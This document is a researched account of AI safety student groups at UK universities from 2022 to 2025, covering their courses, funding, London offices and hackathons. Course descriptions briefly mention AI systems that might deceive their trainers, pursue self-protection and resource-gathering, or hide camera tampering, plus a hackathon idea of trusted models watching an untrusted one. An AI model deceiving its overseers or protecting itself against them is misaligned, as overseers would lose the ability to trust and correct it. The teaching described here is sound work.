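# AI safety student groups at UK universities, 2022 to 2025

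## What the groups are, and the first ones in 2022

An AI safety group is a student-run group that teaches and discusses how to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Only some are registered students' union societies. Most offer an introductory fellowship, which is normally unpaid and consists of about six to eight weekly small-group discussions of set readings. Groups add other activities as they grow. The students' union website entry for the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a well-developed example, lists a six-week intensive course, a research mentorship programme, paper discussions with visiting researchers, and socials. Groups of this kind spread through UK universities between 2022 and 2025.

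Members worry mostly about large harms that have not happened yet. They fear that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, before anyone knows how to make it pursue the aims its makers intended. Researchers call that problem alignment. Other members care more about governance, meaning the laws and institutions that might control the technology.

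The people who started groups in 2022 mostly said they did so because the field was short of workers and universities were full of able students who had never heard of it. *The Tree of Life* (2022), Mukobi's plan for a new group at Stanford, lists this among the assumptions it depends on. A critic on an EA web forum that spring pointed out that Anthropic and Redwood Research, two employers of technical safety researchers, had drawn about a hundred applicants per post in recent hiring rounds, and asked why anyone should build a community around a cause in which fewer than 1% of members would find work. An organiser at Georgia Tech, in the United States, replied that ordinary AI clubs do well although good AI jobs are scarce too, and that vaguely worded job adverts had inflated the number of applicants. This is a fair answer about clubs, but it does not address the critic's further point that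 one shared online course might train as many people while taking much less of the organisers' time.

A general AI society serves students who want to understand AI, build it or make a career in it. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* (2022) recommended ML @ Berkeley, a club in California, as a model. Its 50 members each spent 15 hours a week on projects and courses, and it accepted only about 7% of applicants. An AI safety group may teach some of the same skills, but it starts with the risks of AI.

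Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and many of the first AI safety activities ran inside its university groups. EA groups ask their members to compare several causes, including AI and animal welfare. In 2022 organisers began to separate AI safety groups from EA groups, largely for practical reasons. Mukobi reported that emails about an alignment talk at Stanford attracted students whom the EA organisers had never met, some of whom had heard of the introductory EA course and decided against it. Meanwhile, some EA members felt that their group had no room for anything except AI.

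Oxford's founders launched their group within the university's general AI society. They wrote in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022) that this reached a much larger technical audience than effective altruism (EA) publicity had, and that it was "surprisingly easy" to interest people without mentioning EA. They also noticed that recruiting people already keen on AI narrowed the range of opinion in the group. They later added a note that they no longer endorse everything in the post. The safety team stayed with the AI society until summer 2024, when it left to form the independent Oxford AI Safety Initiative.

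The early UK groups were at Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh. Cambridge had a regular discussion group by 2020, and Oxford's group started in January 2022. The earliest talk that AI Safety Hub Edinburgh lists is David Krueger's on 28 October 2022, about whether deep learning systems can generalise safely.

### A ready-made course

Most early groups ran or adapted a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, which began as an attempt to fix the Cambridge discussion group. The group met to discuss a paper or a blog post. The organisers said this suited nobody, because newcomers could not follow and stopped coming, while the regulars kept explaining the same ideas. In November 2020 Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge and later a researcher at OpenAI, discussed the problem with EA Cambridge and offered to compile a structured set of readings.

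Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world tried the first version of the course between January and March 2021, in two cohorts of five. EA Cambridge opened a second round online that summer, expecting about 50 applications, and received more than 250. The organisers accepted 168 participants and recruited 28 facilitators. About 120 of the participants came to at least three quarters of the discussions, a high rate for a free online course. Participants said afterwards that they were on average 10% more likely to pursue work in AI safety, but this evidence is weaker because only 83 of them filled in the form, and they gave their "before" and "after" answers at the same sitting.

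*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) described the format that student groups later copied. Each week, four to six people with similar knowledge of machine learning spent about two and a half hours on reading and exercises, then met with a facilitator for an hour and a half.

An optional opening week covered the basics of machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Week 1 dealt with what AGI might be and when it might arrive. Week 2 introduced two ways training can go wrong. Outer alignment fails when designers reward something other than what they want, so the system scores well while doing the wrong thing. In a failure of inner alignment, the reward is right, but the system picks up some other goal while learning to earn it. That week's readings included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal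 would give an AGI reason to protect itself and gather resources. Week 3 covered how such failures could end in catastrophe, and in particular whether a misaligned system would deceive the people training it.

The second half covered remedies, starting in week 4 with methods that learn from people by imitating them, collecting their ratings of a system's behaviour, or inferring their goals from what they do. These methods work less well when a task is too hard for a person to judge, so week 5 covered splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check, and having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Week 6 covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, along with more mathematical approaches, and week 7 covered governance. Participants then had four weeks to work on their own projects.

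The readings favoured writers who already thought the danger was serious. A participant from the first round commented under Ngo's post that the revised week 2 assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals, which the participant had come to see wasn't logically necessary. Ngo agreed and swapped in a reading that argued the point.

In summer 2021, governance cohorts for students more interested in policy replaced the last three weeks of the course with other readings. *AI Governance Course* describes the separate programme that followed as eight weeks of readings and discussions plus a four-week project. As a result, many student groups still divide their teaching into a technical track and a governance track.

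In 2022 the people running the course left EA Cambridge and set up a non-profit, BlueDot Impact, to work only on courses. One of them was Jamie Bernardi, an engineer who had quit a job to research AI safety. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, he recalls that he spent four years getting to the forefront of the field and saw that others needed a faster way in. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the call for the February 2023 round, said the same team was in charge under a new name. BlueDot Impact puts its 2022 intake at 400 and says it has now trained more than 10,000 people. It also publishes its curricula, so a student group can use the readings whether or not its members enrol.

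That openness made a group easy to start. Ngo's course had been quick to produce because it reused existing papers and posts. The founder of RAISE, an earlier, failed attempt at an AI safety course, commented with regret under Ngo's announcement that RAISE had tried to write its own material. A student organiser in 2022 did not even have to choose the readings. They only had to make an application form, email the computer science students, sort the applicants into groups and lead the discussions using a facilitator's guide. An organiser with no time for that could instead spend perhaps a couple of hours advertising the Cambridge online course. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports EA groups, would pay for snacks and books. At Oxford, 65 people signed up for the course in the group's first months, enough for 11 cohorts.

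Anything beyond the course took more of organisers' time. Mukobi estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight, hold five half-hour one-to-one meetings and run one event. Four such organisers could teach 64 newcomers and look after 20 committed members. But Mukobi would not have recommended the full plan to a university that lacked either an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers.

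### Imperial in early 2022

The group at Imperial College London shows what a group could do with a different audience. The details come from an American organiser who was urging others to start groups, so they describe what took place but not what failed.

Imperial's EA group ran a weekly reading group on AI safety papers, which drew 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing and AI. It gave away more than 100 books, many of them to postgraduates in the same subjects. In February 2022 it held a research retreat where 11 members worked on entries for a prize contest on "eliciting latent knowledge". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI trained to predict what cameras will show. The AI may in effect know that someone has tampered with a camera, and the task is to train it to report such things even when the picture looks fine. The problem was unsolved, so the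 students were attempting research of their own rather than discussing other people's, as they would have in a fellowship.

The group also ran a seminar series, "AGI Safety", with speakers from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Francis Rhys Ward, the doctoral student who directed the student group, gave a lecture on long-term AI risk in Imperial's AI Ethics module. It may have mattered more than its length suggests, because it reached students who had signed up for a degree course rather than a club.

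Doctoral students ran the group, which brought it close to academic research. On 2 November 2022, Ward and other PhD students from Imperial, King's College London and UCL held a workshop on safe and trustworthy AI at Imperial College London. *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022*, a report by STAI CDT, the doctoral training centre behind the workshop, records over 150 attendees and 39 posters. The workshop was an academic meeting, not a student society event, but it suggests how many researchers an Imperial group could draw on. Imperial students also took the standard course, at least later. Walker's *AI Safety Fundamentals* contains undated notes from an Imperial reading group that worked through it.

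### How many groups there were

In mid-2022 the organiser who described Imperial's activities said they knew of 16 university groups worldwide with significant AI safety activity, though the accompanying list has 17 entries. The five British entries are Oxford's group, EA Cambridge, EA Warwick, the London School of Economics' EA group (LSE EA) and Imperial's. Edinburgh is not listed. By November 2022 the organiser believed the total had reached about 30.

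These figures count active groups, most of them EA groups that did something substantial on AI, such as running a course like AGI Safety Fundamentals. Only nine groups, including Oxford and Cambridge, had run that course itself in the spring. The number of groups may not really have doubled in a few months. The organiser had asked readers to report any groups missing from the list, so part of the increase may be groups that already existed. But a new academic year had begun in between, so some of the growth is probably real.

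OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the "explosion of AI in the public consciousness" from then. This first rise in groups came earlier, so ChatGPT cannot explain it, though it may have affected the groups later. A free curriculum and a network of EA groups willing to try it are more likely causes. There was also plenty of room to grow, since more than 80 universities had an EA group at the time.

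### The risks that organisers saw

Advocates of the groups worried that clumsy recruiting would put students off. Talk of machines ending civilisation can sound absurd, and a student who first hears the argument made badly may not come back. The Georgia Tech organisers' solution was to start small and ask for comments before emailing a whole university. They also preferred to leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to look more mainstream. This probably helped turnout, but it meant that some students learned the course's main subject only after they had shown interest.

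Mukobi was also cautious about staff. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) quotes the Stanford plan to guard against "reputational hazards" by putting students first and avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Imperial's group had done nearly the opposite, with a lecture in a degree module.

The more serious worry was that a group might speed up the development of AGI, because students who came away more impressed by its power than by its dangers might go on to build it. EA Cambridge had heard this objection to its course from the start, and answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety.

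The danger was greater for groups that taught practical skills. In November 2022 an organiser familiar with the Oxford programme commented on the post that recommended copying ML @ Berkeley, explaining why Oxford made students take the reading course before joining a research project. Machine learning students wanted projects so badly, the organiser said, that without this filter the group might train people who were mainly interested in making AI more capable. The post's author suggested replacing the readings with a more technical training programme, during which organisers could gauge how much each student cared about safety. Both filters depend on organisers judging motives correctly, and students who want a project have good reason to exaggerate their concern for safety.

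## London, 2022 to 2025: paid support, shared offices and hackathons

Student volunteers ran the groups in 2022. Those in London soon had help from paid staff at London EA Hub, which renamed itself Arcadia Impact around January 2024. The staff supported the EA groups at Imperial, University College London (UCL), King's College London and LSE.

Joe Hardie, one of Arcadia's two directors, started an EA group while studying at the University of Sussex. In a 2025 interview with Gergő Gaspar, who blogs about recruiting and training people for AI safety, Hardie recalled meeting a few others who wanted to organise full-time after graduating. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of this kind of work, was offering money for it around then. The team got a first grant and set up a formal organisation a few months later. They chose London because it had many able students and, they thought, too little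 going on for them.

When Arcadia Impact announced its new name, it also explained that the four universities had over 114,000 students between them, but their groups had "historically lacked consistent organiser capacity". Paid staff could keep working through exams and after a group's leaders graduated. They mentored the student organisers, encouraged the groups to work together and ran retreats.

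The announcement also claimed that the groups had reached hundreds of students since the organisation began, and that over 200 had applied to reading groups. Arcadia was hiring at the time and had reason to sound successful. The reading group figure counts applications and covers EA groups, which discuss several causes, so it does not show how many students got a place, stayed to the end or wanted to study AI.

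LEAH, Arcadia's coworking space in central London, began as an office started by UCL's EA group. In the eight and a half months after LEAH moved in May 2023, Arcadia logged more than 2,800 visits by 191 people, totalling over 21,000 hours. That is about seven and a half hours a visit, so most people probably came to do a day's work. Arcadia also held reading groups and socials there, but these can't have made up much of those hours.

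### What the grants paid for

Three grants from Open Philanthropy paid for most of this. The first, in November 2022, was $445,000 for EA groups at the four universities and a coworking space for people working on EA-related projects. Open Philanthropy did not mention AI when describing the grant, but filed it under global catastrophic risks, which include risks from AI.

The second grant came a year later and was slightly smaller, at £318,410 ($405,254). According to Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact* (2023), it funded "effective altruism and AI safety groups" at the same universities and, again, a coworking space. The third grant, in October 2024, was £1,256,600 (about $1.64 million). Open Philanthropy said it was for the office, EA groups in London and two AI safety projects. The projects were Safe AI London (SAIL), which Arcadia runs for people in London who want to work on AI safety,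 and London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, a full-time research programme.

The stated purpose had clearly moved towards AI safety, but the student groups themselves may have changed less. Only the second grant mentions AI safety groups at the universities. In its own announcement about two months later, Arcadia called the groups it supported there EA groups and put its AI safety work under SAIL. In 2025 Hardie was still saying that Arcadia would love to support AI safety societies at London universities. Much of the new money seems to have gone to programmes Arcadia ran itself.

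The three grants add up to almost $2.5 million, but the total is a poor measure of what student groups cost, because each grant included an office that professionals also used and Open Philanthropy gave no breakdown. The third grant was four times the size of the second, but it also covered LASR Labs, which paid each participant £11,000. Hardie's description of the staff is a better guide. In 2025 Arcadia had a core budget of about $1.6 million and seven full-time employees. Hardie named one of them as working on student group support, and that employee also ran a research programme.

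### Reading groups and research projects

SAIL began with in-person reading groups, some of which used technical and governance versions of BlueDot Impact's course. Students in London could therefore take much the same course as BlueDot's online participants.

Hardie told Gaspar that Arcadia had done less with SAIL over the past year or so than it would have liked, because other projects had taken up its time, and that SAIL was now mainly a website and newsletter. The EA Forum's *field building* page dates the interview to 8 July 2025, but the conversation was probably earlier, because Hardie mentioned that LASR Labs had just closed a round of applications, and the deadline for its summer 2025 round was 26 April. If so, SAIL was already less active at about the time Open Philanthropy made the grant that named it. Lack of interest does not seem to have caused the decline, since Hardie said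 that people who came across the website were often interested.

Students could also join Impact Research Groups, an eight-week programme in which small teams do a research project with a mentor. One cohort had about 40 people, mostly undergraduates. The programme covers biosecurity, global health and animal welfare as well as technical AI safety and AI governance, so perhaps half or fewer of those 40 worked on AI.

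In its call for mentors, Arcadia Impact set out the plan for the autumn 2025 round. On the first Saturday, mentors would pitch project ideas at Arcadia's office and students would rank them. On the Sunday, the students would join teams of two to four and start narrowing down a question with their mentor. For the next seven weeks, they would spend at least five hours a week on the project, including about an hour with the mentor. Each team would hand in roughly 2,000 words in mid-December and later give a ten-minute talk at an awards ceremony, where the best team would win £2,000.

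The 35-hour minimum is only a little more than participants in the original AGI Safety Fundamentals course were expected to spend on reading and discussion, but the students finish with work they can show to someone. Hardie said that the research groups had been very popular and that students were excited to do research, though Arcadia was still working out how such programmes compared with reading groups. Research groups take more work to run than reading groups because somebody has to find a mentor for every team. Hardie said, without giving numbers, that most participants were still studying, while some graduates had found jobs in the area they had researched and others had helped to run groups at their universities.

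Arcadia set up a separate programme, the Orion AI Governance Initiative, for students interested in policy. Its main course ran full-time for a week and covered how AI works (including some of the mathematics), the supply chains for AI hardware, and different approaches to regulation. Hardie thought policy degrees left out the technical part. Most students then spent two weeks on a project, and many also had a mentor who worked in AI governance. In summer 2025 Arcadia planned to place two interns with think tanks.

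### An office for working researchers

Fox, Brozowski and colleagues opened the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre with a shared office, in September 2023. They chose London because the main AI companies had offices there, the government had taken an interest in AI safety, and many researchers could not or would not move to California. Early tenants included two research organisations, Apollo Research and Leap Labs, and two programmes that train researchers, ARENA and an extension of MATS.

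BlueDot Impact also worked from LISA, so the people who wrote the student groups' usual readings shared a building with researchers. Jamie Bernardi, who had helped set up BlueDot, sat on LISA's advisory board, which had a say in who could join. LISA meant to admit mainly people who had already done good AI safety research or who had a convincing reference, so a second-year undergraduate who had just finished an introductory fellowship would probably not have qualified. It also charged long-term residents. Some residents had ties to Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh or Imperial, but they were there as researchers.

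Fox and colleagues' case for LISA bears on the 2022 argument about whether the field had jobs for the people student groups recruited. They wrote that many strong researchers still struggled to find work after finishing MATS or a relevant doctorate, because there were so few posts. Their answer was an office where such people could work together and perhaps start their own organisations. They were asking for support, so they had reason to stress the problem. But they also wanted the field to grow, and their account still matches the forum critic's doubt that it could employ everyone.

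In a funding appeal, LISA put the cost of staff and a basic office for 120 researchers at $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per researcher. Adding cheaper desks and ten research fellowships would bring the total to about $3.7 million. Open Philanthropy had already helped to pay for the first six months. Its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a further grant to LISA of £1,268,000 for general support in March 2025. This grant was separate from Arcadia's three, although almost the same size as the third.

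Safe AI London Ltd is the registered name of LISA, not of Arcadia's project SAIL. LISA registered as a charity on 14 January 2025 and uses "London Initiative for Safe AI" as its working name, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. Arcadia registered as a charity in its own right six weeks later, as the Charity Commission's *ARCADIA IMPACT* shows.

### How Arcadia came to use LISA

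When Arcadia announced its new name, a reader asked how it was related to LISA. Arcadia replied that the two "aren't connected in any official capacity" and had not worked together on any project. Arcadia ran events for students and young professionals who were new to AI safety, and most users of its office came as individuals. LISA catered for people already doing research and housed whole organisations and training programmes. A few people had signed up to both.

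By October 2024 Arcadia's research programme was working from LISA's office. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, described 13 weeks of full-time work in which small teams each wrote a paper with an experienced supervisor. The programme had previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs, and Robertson reported that four of its five teams in 2023 had papers accepted at academic workshops or conferences. In its next call for applications, LASR Labs quoted one participant, probably one of its happier ones, who found the LISA offices exciting and now intended to work on AI safety full-time.

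Undergraduates could get into LASR Labs, but they had to pass a coding test and compete with software engineers and people with doctorates. The round that closed in spring 2025 drew about 500 applications. Hardie said most participants already understood AI safety fairly well and many had taken a course such as AGI Safety Fundamentals. These courses are the clearest link between the student groups' teaching and the research at LISA, though many of the participants who took one may have done so online or after graduating.

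According to Arcadia Impact's *LEAH Coworking Space*, the charity put its office under a new project called Impact First as it focused its core programmes on AI safety. Impact First helps students and people early in their careers explore work on a range of global problems.

### A hackathon weekend

SAIL also worked with Apart Research, which organises hackathons and mentors new researchers, to bring newcomers to LISA's building for at least two hackathons, where teams build something in a few days. These presumably took place after Arcadia said it had never worked with LISA.

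Safe AI London's *Hackathon* advertised one of them to people who might start an AI safety company. The event opened at 5 pm on a Friday with a talk by Esben Kran, Apart's co-director. The organisers suggested problems such as keeping AI systems from being stolen and managing the risks when many systems interact. After the talk, people met possible collaborators, formed teams and discussed ideas until the venue closed at 10 pm. Anyone who arrived alone could ask SAIL's facilitators for help finding a team.

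The venue was open from 10 am to 10 pm on Saturday and Sunday, and SAIL provided dinner. Teams worked on the beginnings of a company, submitted their projects to a panel of judges on Sunday, and presented them to one another that evening. They could win up to $1,000 and possibly continue in a programme that Apart was starting for new companies. According to the event page, nine people attended.

The other hackathon had the same timetable, but its task was to build interactive demonstrations of what AI can do and how it might go wrong, for policymakers and the public as well as researchers. Safe AI London told entrants to sign up with Apart too and planned to stream the opening talk, so LISA was probably one of several sites. If the first event also had teams elsewhere, the figure of nine would cover only London. Either way, the gathering was small, and a full weekend is a large commitment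 for someone who is only curious.

### UCL, Imperial and King's

On 20 February 2024, Ivana He and Charlie Harrison hosted a debate at UCL on whether AI is an existential threat to humanity. 131 people registered, but the event was free, so the audience may have been smaller. *AI Safety Debate* (2024) lists two speakers for the motion: Chris Watkins, a professor of computer science at Royal Holloway, and Reuben Adams, a doctoral student in AI at UCL. Tom Ough, a freelance writer, moderated.

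The UCL event's title asked about existential risk, a term Georgia Tech's organisers had kept out of their publicity in 2022. The UCL hosts pointed out that prominent open letters in 2023 had called for a pause in AI development and compared the risk to that of pandemics and nuclear war, so by then many students would have heard of the idea.

There is no sign that UCL had a dedicated AI safety society in these years. *The Home of Artificial Intelligence at UCL* describes the UCL AI Society, a general society in the students' union, as open to students of any subject who want to understand, build or question AI. The society says it supports safe and ethical use of AI, but it mainly runs talks, tutorials and workshops on the technology. Imperial College's Artificial Intelligence Society is also a general society rather than an AI safety group. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advertises practical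 workshops, panels with people from industry and networking.

Imperial's students were unusually active in early 2022, but there are far fewer records of what they did afterwards. Arcadia kept supporting the EA group, though it is unclear whether the seminars and research retreats continued.

Doctoral students at King's started an AI ethics reading group without EA involvement. King's leads the doctoral centre behind the 2022 workshop at Imperial, according to STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*. Two of the centre's students, Mackenzie Jorgensen and Jazon Szabo, set up the group online in spring 2021 because they wanted students from different subjects to discuss how AI affects society. They told STAI CDT that interest grew in autumn 2022, when they began to meet in person and invited students from other departments and nearby universities. There was then enough interest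 for the group to meet every other week.

The readings differed from those of AGI Safety Fundamentals. One paper was about what the African idea of ubuntu could add to AI ethics, which usually draws on Western philosophy. Another was about the dangers of prediction algorithms in public administration, and its author came to present it. The group also read a survey of the harms that language models might cause. These are mostly problems that AI already causes or soon could, so the group only partly counts as an AI safety group. It changed the plans of at least one attendee, a philosophy undergraduate who wrote a thesis on AI ethics and went on to a master's in the subject. Near the end of their doctorates, Jorgensen and Szabo handed the in-person meetings over to two younger PhD students.

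## Outside London: Warwick, Durham, St Andrews, Bristol, Nottingham and Cardiff

Students at Warwick, Durham, St Andrews, Bristol, Nottingham and Cardiff seem to have run their AI safety groups without paid local staff like those Arcadia Impact provided in London. They also left fewer records. None of the groups seems to have published a founding date, so the dates here come from students' union pages, a student newspaper and the groups' own websites. These sources mostly show that a group existed by a certain time, and it may have begun well before.

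### Warwick's joint course

Warwick came first, with EA Warwick already among the active groups an American organiser counted in mid-2022. The course it now runs with Warwick AI, the university's general AI society, is harder to date. On its students' union page, Warwick AI announced a discussion group with the EA society on how AI may affect the world now and later. In the same text, it promised its "first ever" summit in the second term, which Warwick AI (2024) advertised for 17 and 18 February 2024. The announcement therefore dates from the academic year 2023/24, though the two societies may have worked together before that.

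Safety was a small part of what Warwick AI did. The society held weekly coding evenings, taught Python and helped students build things, including a walking robot cat. One of the twelve items on its summit programme was a panel on AI safety, to which it invited speakers from Google DeepMind, Oxford University, Arcadia Impact and Conjecture, an AI safety company. Students who had come for the talk on start-ups or the blockchain workshop could also hear from people who worked on AI risk professionally.

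The joint course lasts seven weeks. According to EA Warwick's *Reading Groups*, everyone covers the common themes of AI safety together in the first sessions. Students then choose a technical or governance track, with weekly readings and small-group discussions, and can develop a project afterwards.

The course outline resembles that of AGI Safety Fundamentals but is much shorter. The seven weeks also include shared sessions and a project, which leaves perhaps three or four weeks for the track, enough to introduce a subject but not to cover it in depth. EA Warwick nevertheless advertised the course as an "entry door to a career" in the field.

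Applications for the autumn 2025 round closed on 17 October, and EA Warwick offered the course again with a deadline of 23 January. Warwick SU's *Effective Altruism* entry for 2026/27 still lists the AI safety discussion group as one of six programmes open for the first term. It also lists two AI safety officers on the committee and advertises an AI safety hackathon. It doesn't mention Warwick AI, so it is unclear whether the general society is still a partner.

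### Durham and St Andrews

Either Durham or St Andrews may have come next. Durham SU was listing a group on safe and ethical AI by May 2024. Its organisers said discussion about AI had "exploded in recent years". They planned weekly meetings that would follow a governance curriculum for "the politically-minded", an alignment curriculum on technical solutions, or both, depending on demand. A group like this is about the cheapest kind to run, because the organisers need little more than a room and a link to the readings.

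By autumn 2025 Durham had a more ambitious group, the Durham AI Safety Initiative (DAISI). It is unclear whether the first organisers renamed their group or new students started another. DAISI replaced the weekly curriculum with separate activities for beginners and for people who already knew the subject.

Durham AI Safety Initiative runs introductory seminars for beginners. *Our Programs* describes each one as a presentation with long breaks for questions and discussion, where the organisers encourage "dumb" questions. Recent topics included interpretability and evals, which are tests of what AI models can do. Another seminar used DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, to introduce AI's role in relations between the United States and China. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, so that seminar probably took place later.

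The in-depth reading groups at Durham AI Safety Initiative (DAISI) suit people with some prior knowledge. Anyone can suggest a paper and present it briefly before the group discusses it. DAISI advertises these sessions as a chance to discuss papers with PhD students who specialise in the area. Its *About Us* page lists four student organisers and two PhD researchers, one working on interpretability and the other on law, which probably explains why the group reads legal and policy papers as well as technical ones. DAISI also offers one-to-one support and workshops on safety techniques, though it gives little detail about the workshops.

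A leaflet on research projects from Durham AI Safety Initiative (DAISI) links to lists of open research problems and to free mentoring, and offers the group's help with choosing a question. It dates from about October 2025, since it refers to a September call at the UN for international limits on AI as "last month". A dissertation is a sensible place to begin because students have to write one anyway, so choosing an AI safety topic adds much less work than a separate research project would. Students can also use the result when applying for fellowships.

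Durham AI Safety Initiative (DAISI) claims on its students' union page that members have published at top AI and law conferences, taken part in the research training programme MATS and gone on to study AI ethics at Cambridge. The page gives no numbers, and the group's PhD researchers would try to publish even without a student group. Some evidence supports the claim about AI conferences. A Durham student and AI safety group organiser has a personal website that features the paper *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* and lists work at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI and at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Workshop papers usually face an easier review than main conference papers, but few students publish anything before they graduate. Durham SU still listed DAISI in July 2026.

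The St Andrews group had a more public launch, but its later activity is hard to trace. Ramillon, in *AI Safety Hub Launched in St Andrews*, an undated article for the student newspaper *The Saint*, named the founders as Štěpán Los, Parth Goyal and Elias Malisi. Ramillon wrote that the European Union was still creating its law on AI. The EU adopted that law in spring 2024, so the hub probably opened in the academic year 2023/24.

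The founders planned an intensive seven-to-eight-week programme of in-person discussions and exercises. Students would join a waiting list, and by the end of the programme they could develop a substantial project of their own. Goyal told Ramillon that uncontrolled or misaligned AI posed an existential risk, and described the hub as "a movement" as well as an educational initiative.

All this describes a plan, and there is no record of how many people joined or finished. In March 2026, the St Andrews Students' Association's list, *Societies*, included an effective altruism society and a general AI society called STA-AI, but no AI safety society. The hub may have continued without affiliating to the students' union, or it may have closed when its founders graduated or got busy.

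### Bristol, Nottingham and Cardiff

The earliest dated sessions of BAISC, Bristol's student-run AI safety group, are from "Winter-2025", which could mean the start or the end of that year. An early version of *University of Bristol's Student-Run AI Safety Group* had "EA Bristol" in its web address, so BAISC probably began inside the EA group. The early version offered everyone the same syllabus.

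The group later divided its programme into core, technical and policy reading groups. BAISC recommends the core group to anyone who wants the big ideas "with a very low barrier of entry", and its sessions connect the technical questions with the policy ones. Students at Warwick start together and then separate, whereas Bristol kept the general group running alongside the two specialist ones, so newcomers could stay in it without choosing between technical and policy work. The drawback is that someone has to prepare three sets of sessions, and BAISC names only one organiser, Anirdesh Shankar.

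BAISC saved some of that work by basing its sessions on BlueDot Impact's alignment course and the ARENA curriculum. ARENA, which trains researchers at LISA in London, publishes its teaching material as coding exercises. Students fill in the missing pieces of a partly written program and run ready-made tests to check their work. Early exercises cover simple neural networks. In later ones, students build a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and investigate what its parts do. These exercises teach some of the skills that technical safety researchers use. BlueDot's course complements them by teaching the arguments about why AI might be dangerous, mostly through reading and discussion.

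It is uncertain whether BAISC was still active in 2026. In November 2026, EA Bristol's *Effective Altruism Bristol* listed a thesis programme, mentoring and coworking sessions as its core projects, with no AI safety reading group. BAISC may have become independent or stopped by then.

Nottingham's group, NAISI, was active in 2026. NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group* lists two fellowships for spring 2026, a technical one organised by Zachary Levin and a governance one organised by Lloyd Rhodes. It gives no founding date, and the technical fellowship could have begun in 2025. NAISI, too, based its technical sessions partly on ARENA and BlueDot's alignment course, and it used BlueDot's governance course and other material for governance.

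The groups borrowed more than teaching materials. NAISI and BAISC introduce themselves to new members in the same words, from the statement of their aim to the reasons for joining. One group must have copied the other, or both used the same template. Copying is sensible for volunteers with degrees to finish, but it can make a new group look well established before it has held a meeting, so a polished website is weak evidence that a group is very active.

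The shared text also promises newcomers "low-hanging research opportunities" and the chance to make real contributions early in their careers. Durham's leaflet similarly urges students to "get in early". This may describe the research fairly, since a young field has many unanswered questions, but it is less reliable as career advice given the shortage of posts that LISA's founders described.

AI Safety Cardiff University may not have existed before 2026. Its students' union page has no founding date, and the only evidence of the society comes from 2026. Membership is free, and members can apply for a beginners' course called the "Fundamentals Fellowship". The society also runs talks, discussions and socials for students of any subject, with free food. Topics include interpretability, biosecurity, AI law, and policy in Britain, the United States, the EU and China.

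Cardiff's organisers are unusually frank in their publicity. They tell students that powerful AI might be hard to control and "could go very badly wrong", and they ask applicants to be willing to think seriously about long-term risks. This may put some students off, but those who apply know what the course is about.

### Durham's site for a global hackathon

On 22 and 23 November 2025, DAISI hosted a local site of the Defensive Acceleration Hackathon. BlueDot Impact ran the event worldwide with Apart Research, which was also SAIL's partner in the hackathons at LISA. "Defensive acceleration", or def/acc, means developing protective technology faster, so that it keeps pace with technology that can harm people.

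The plan seems to have grown out of a smaller event in London. *hacking away at p doom*, the organisers' account, describes a dozen teams working for more than 12 hours on products that would both contribute to AI safety and make money. The organisers wrote that the event went so well that BlueDot and its partners wanted to hold another on 22 November.

The Durham AI Safety Initiative ran the *DAISI AI Security Hackathon* (2025) as the Durham site of a global event. The task was to build a prototype that could help protect people from biological or cyber threats made worse by AI. Students could enter without a team, an idea or a background in computer science. Only Durham students could attend in person, but others could enter the global event online.

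Entrants had to register on the local event page to attend, and again on Apart's website to be eligible for prizes. The link to Apart's website was in the confirmation email for the first registration, so anyone who overlooked it could have spent the weekend on an ineligible project.

Beginners could have made only rough versions of the suggested projects in a weekend. Trajectory Labs' *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*, the page for the Toronto site, proposed a system that would look for new diseases in wastewater and airport screening data. Other suggestions were a dashboard on which trusted AI models would watch a less trusted one for signs of bad behaviour, and a tool to help convert old software into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. The Durham organiser with the personal website lists a project from Apart's def/acc hackathon, apparently on watermarking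 code written by language models so that people can recognise it later.

The event page lists 14 attendees, a normal number for a small site. Cape Town had 13, according to AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart* (2025), and Toronto had 26. The San Francisco site was far larger, with 156 according to BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025). These totals may include people who registered but did not attend.

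The Durham students competed with entrants worldwide for a share of $10,000 in prizes. BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025), the page for the London site at LISA, advertised more than 1,000 participants worldwide, including over 70 in London. BlueDot wanted engineers and researchers at the London site and promised to "keep a high talent bar". If BlueDot's total was right, the Durham students, many of them beginners, made up between 1% and 2% of the participants.

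For a student, the other prizes may have mattered more than the money. DAISI told entrants that the top teams would get a fully paid trip to London for BlueDot Impact's incubator week, from 1 to 5 December, and that winners would have guaranteed places on BlueDot's AGI Strategy course. The terms were different in New York, where BlueDot offered the incubator week to the winning team and a place on the course to anyone who submitted a project. If the New York terms also applied in Durham, every team there that submitted a project could take the course.

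A Durham student with no experience could join a team on Saturday, submit a project on Sunday and, if it was among the best, attend the incubator week in London eight days later. Very few participants could get that far, and there is no sign that a Durham team did. The course was a more realistic next step for most of them.

The arrangement also suited the organisers. DAISI had to find a room, buy food and persuade students to come, while BlueDot and Apart supplied the theme, the competition and the prizes. A handful of volunteers could hardly have offered a $10,000 prize fund or a week in London alone.

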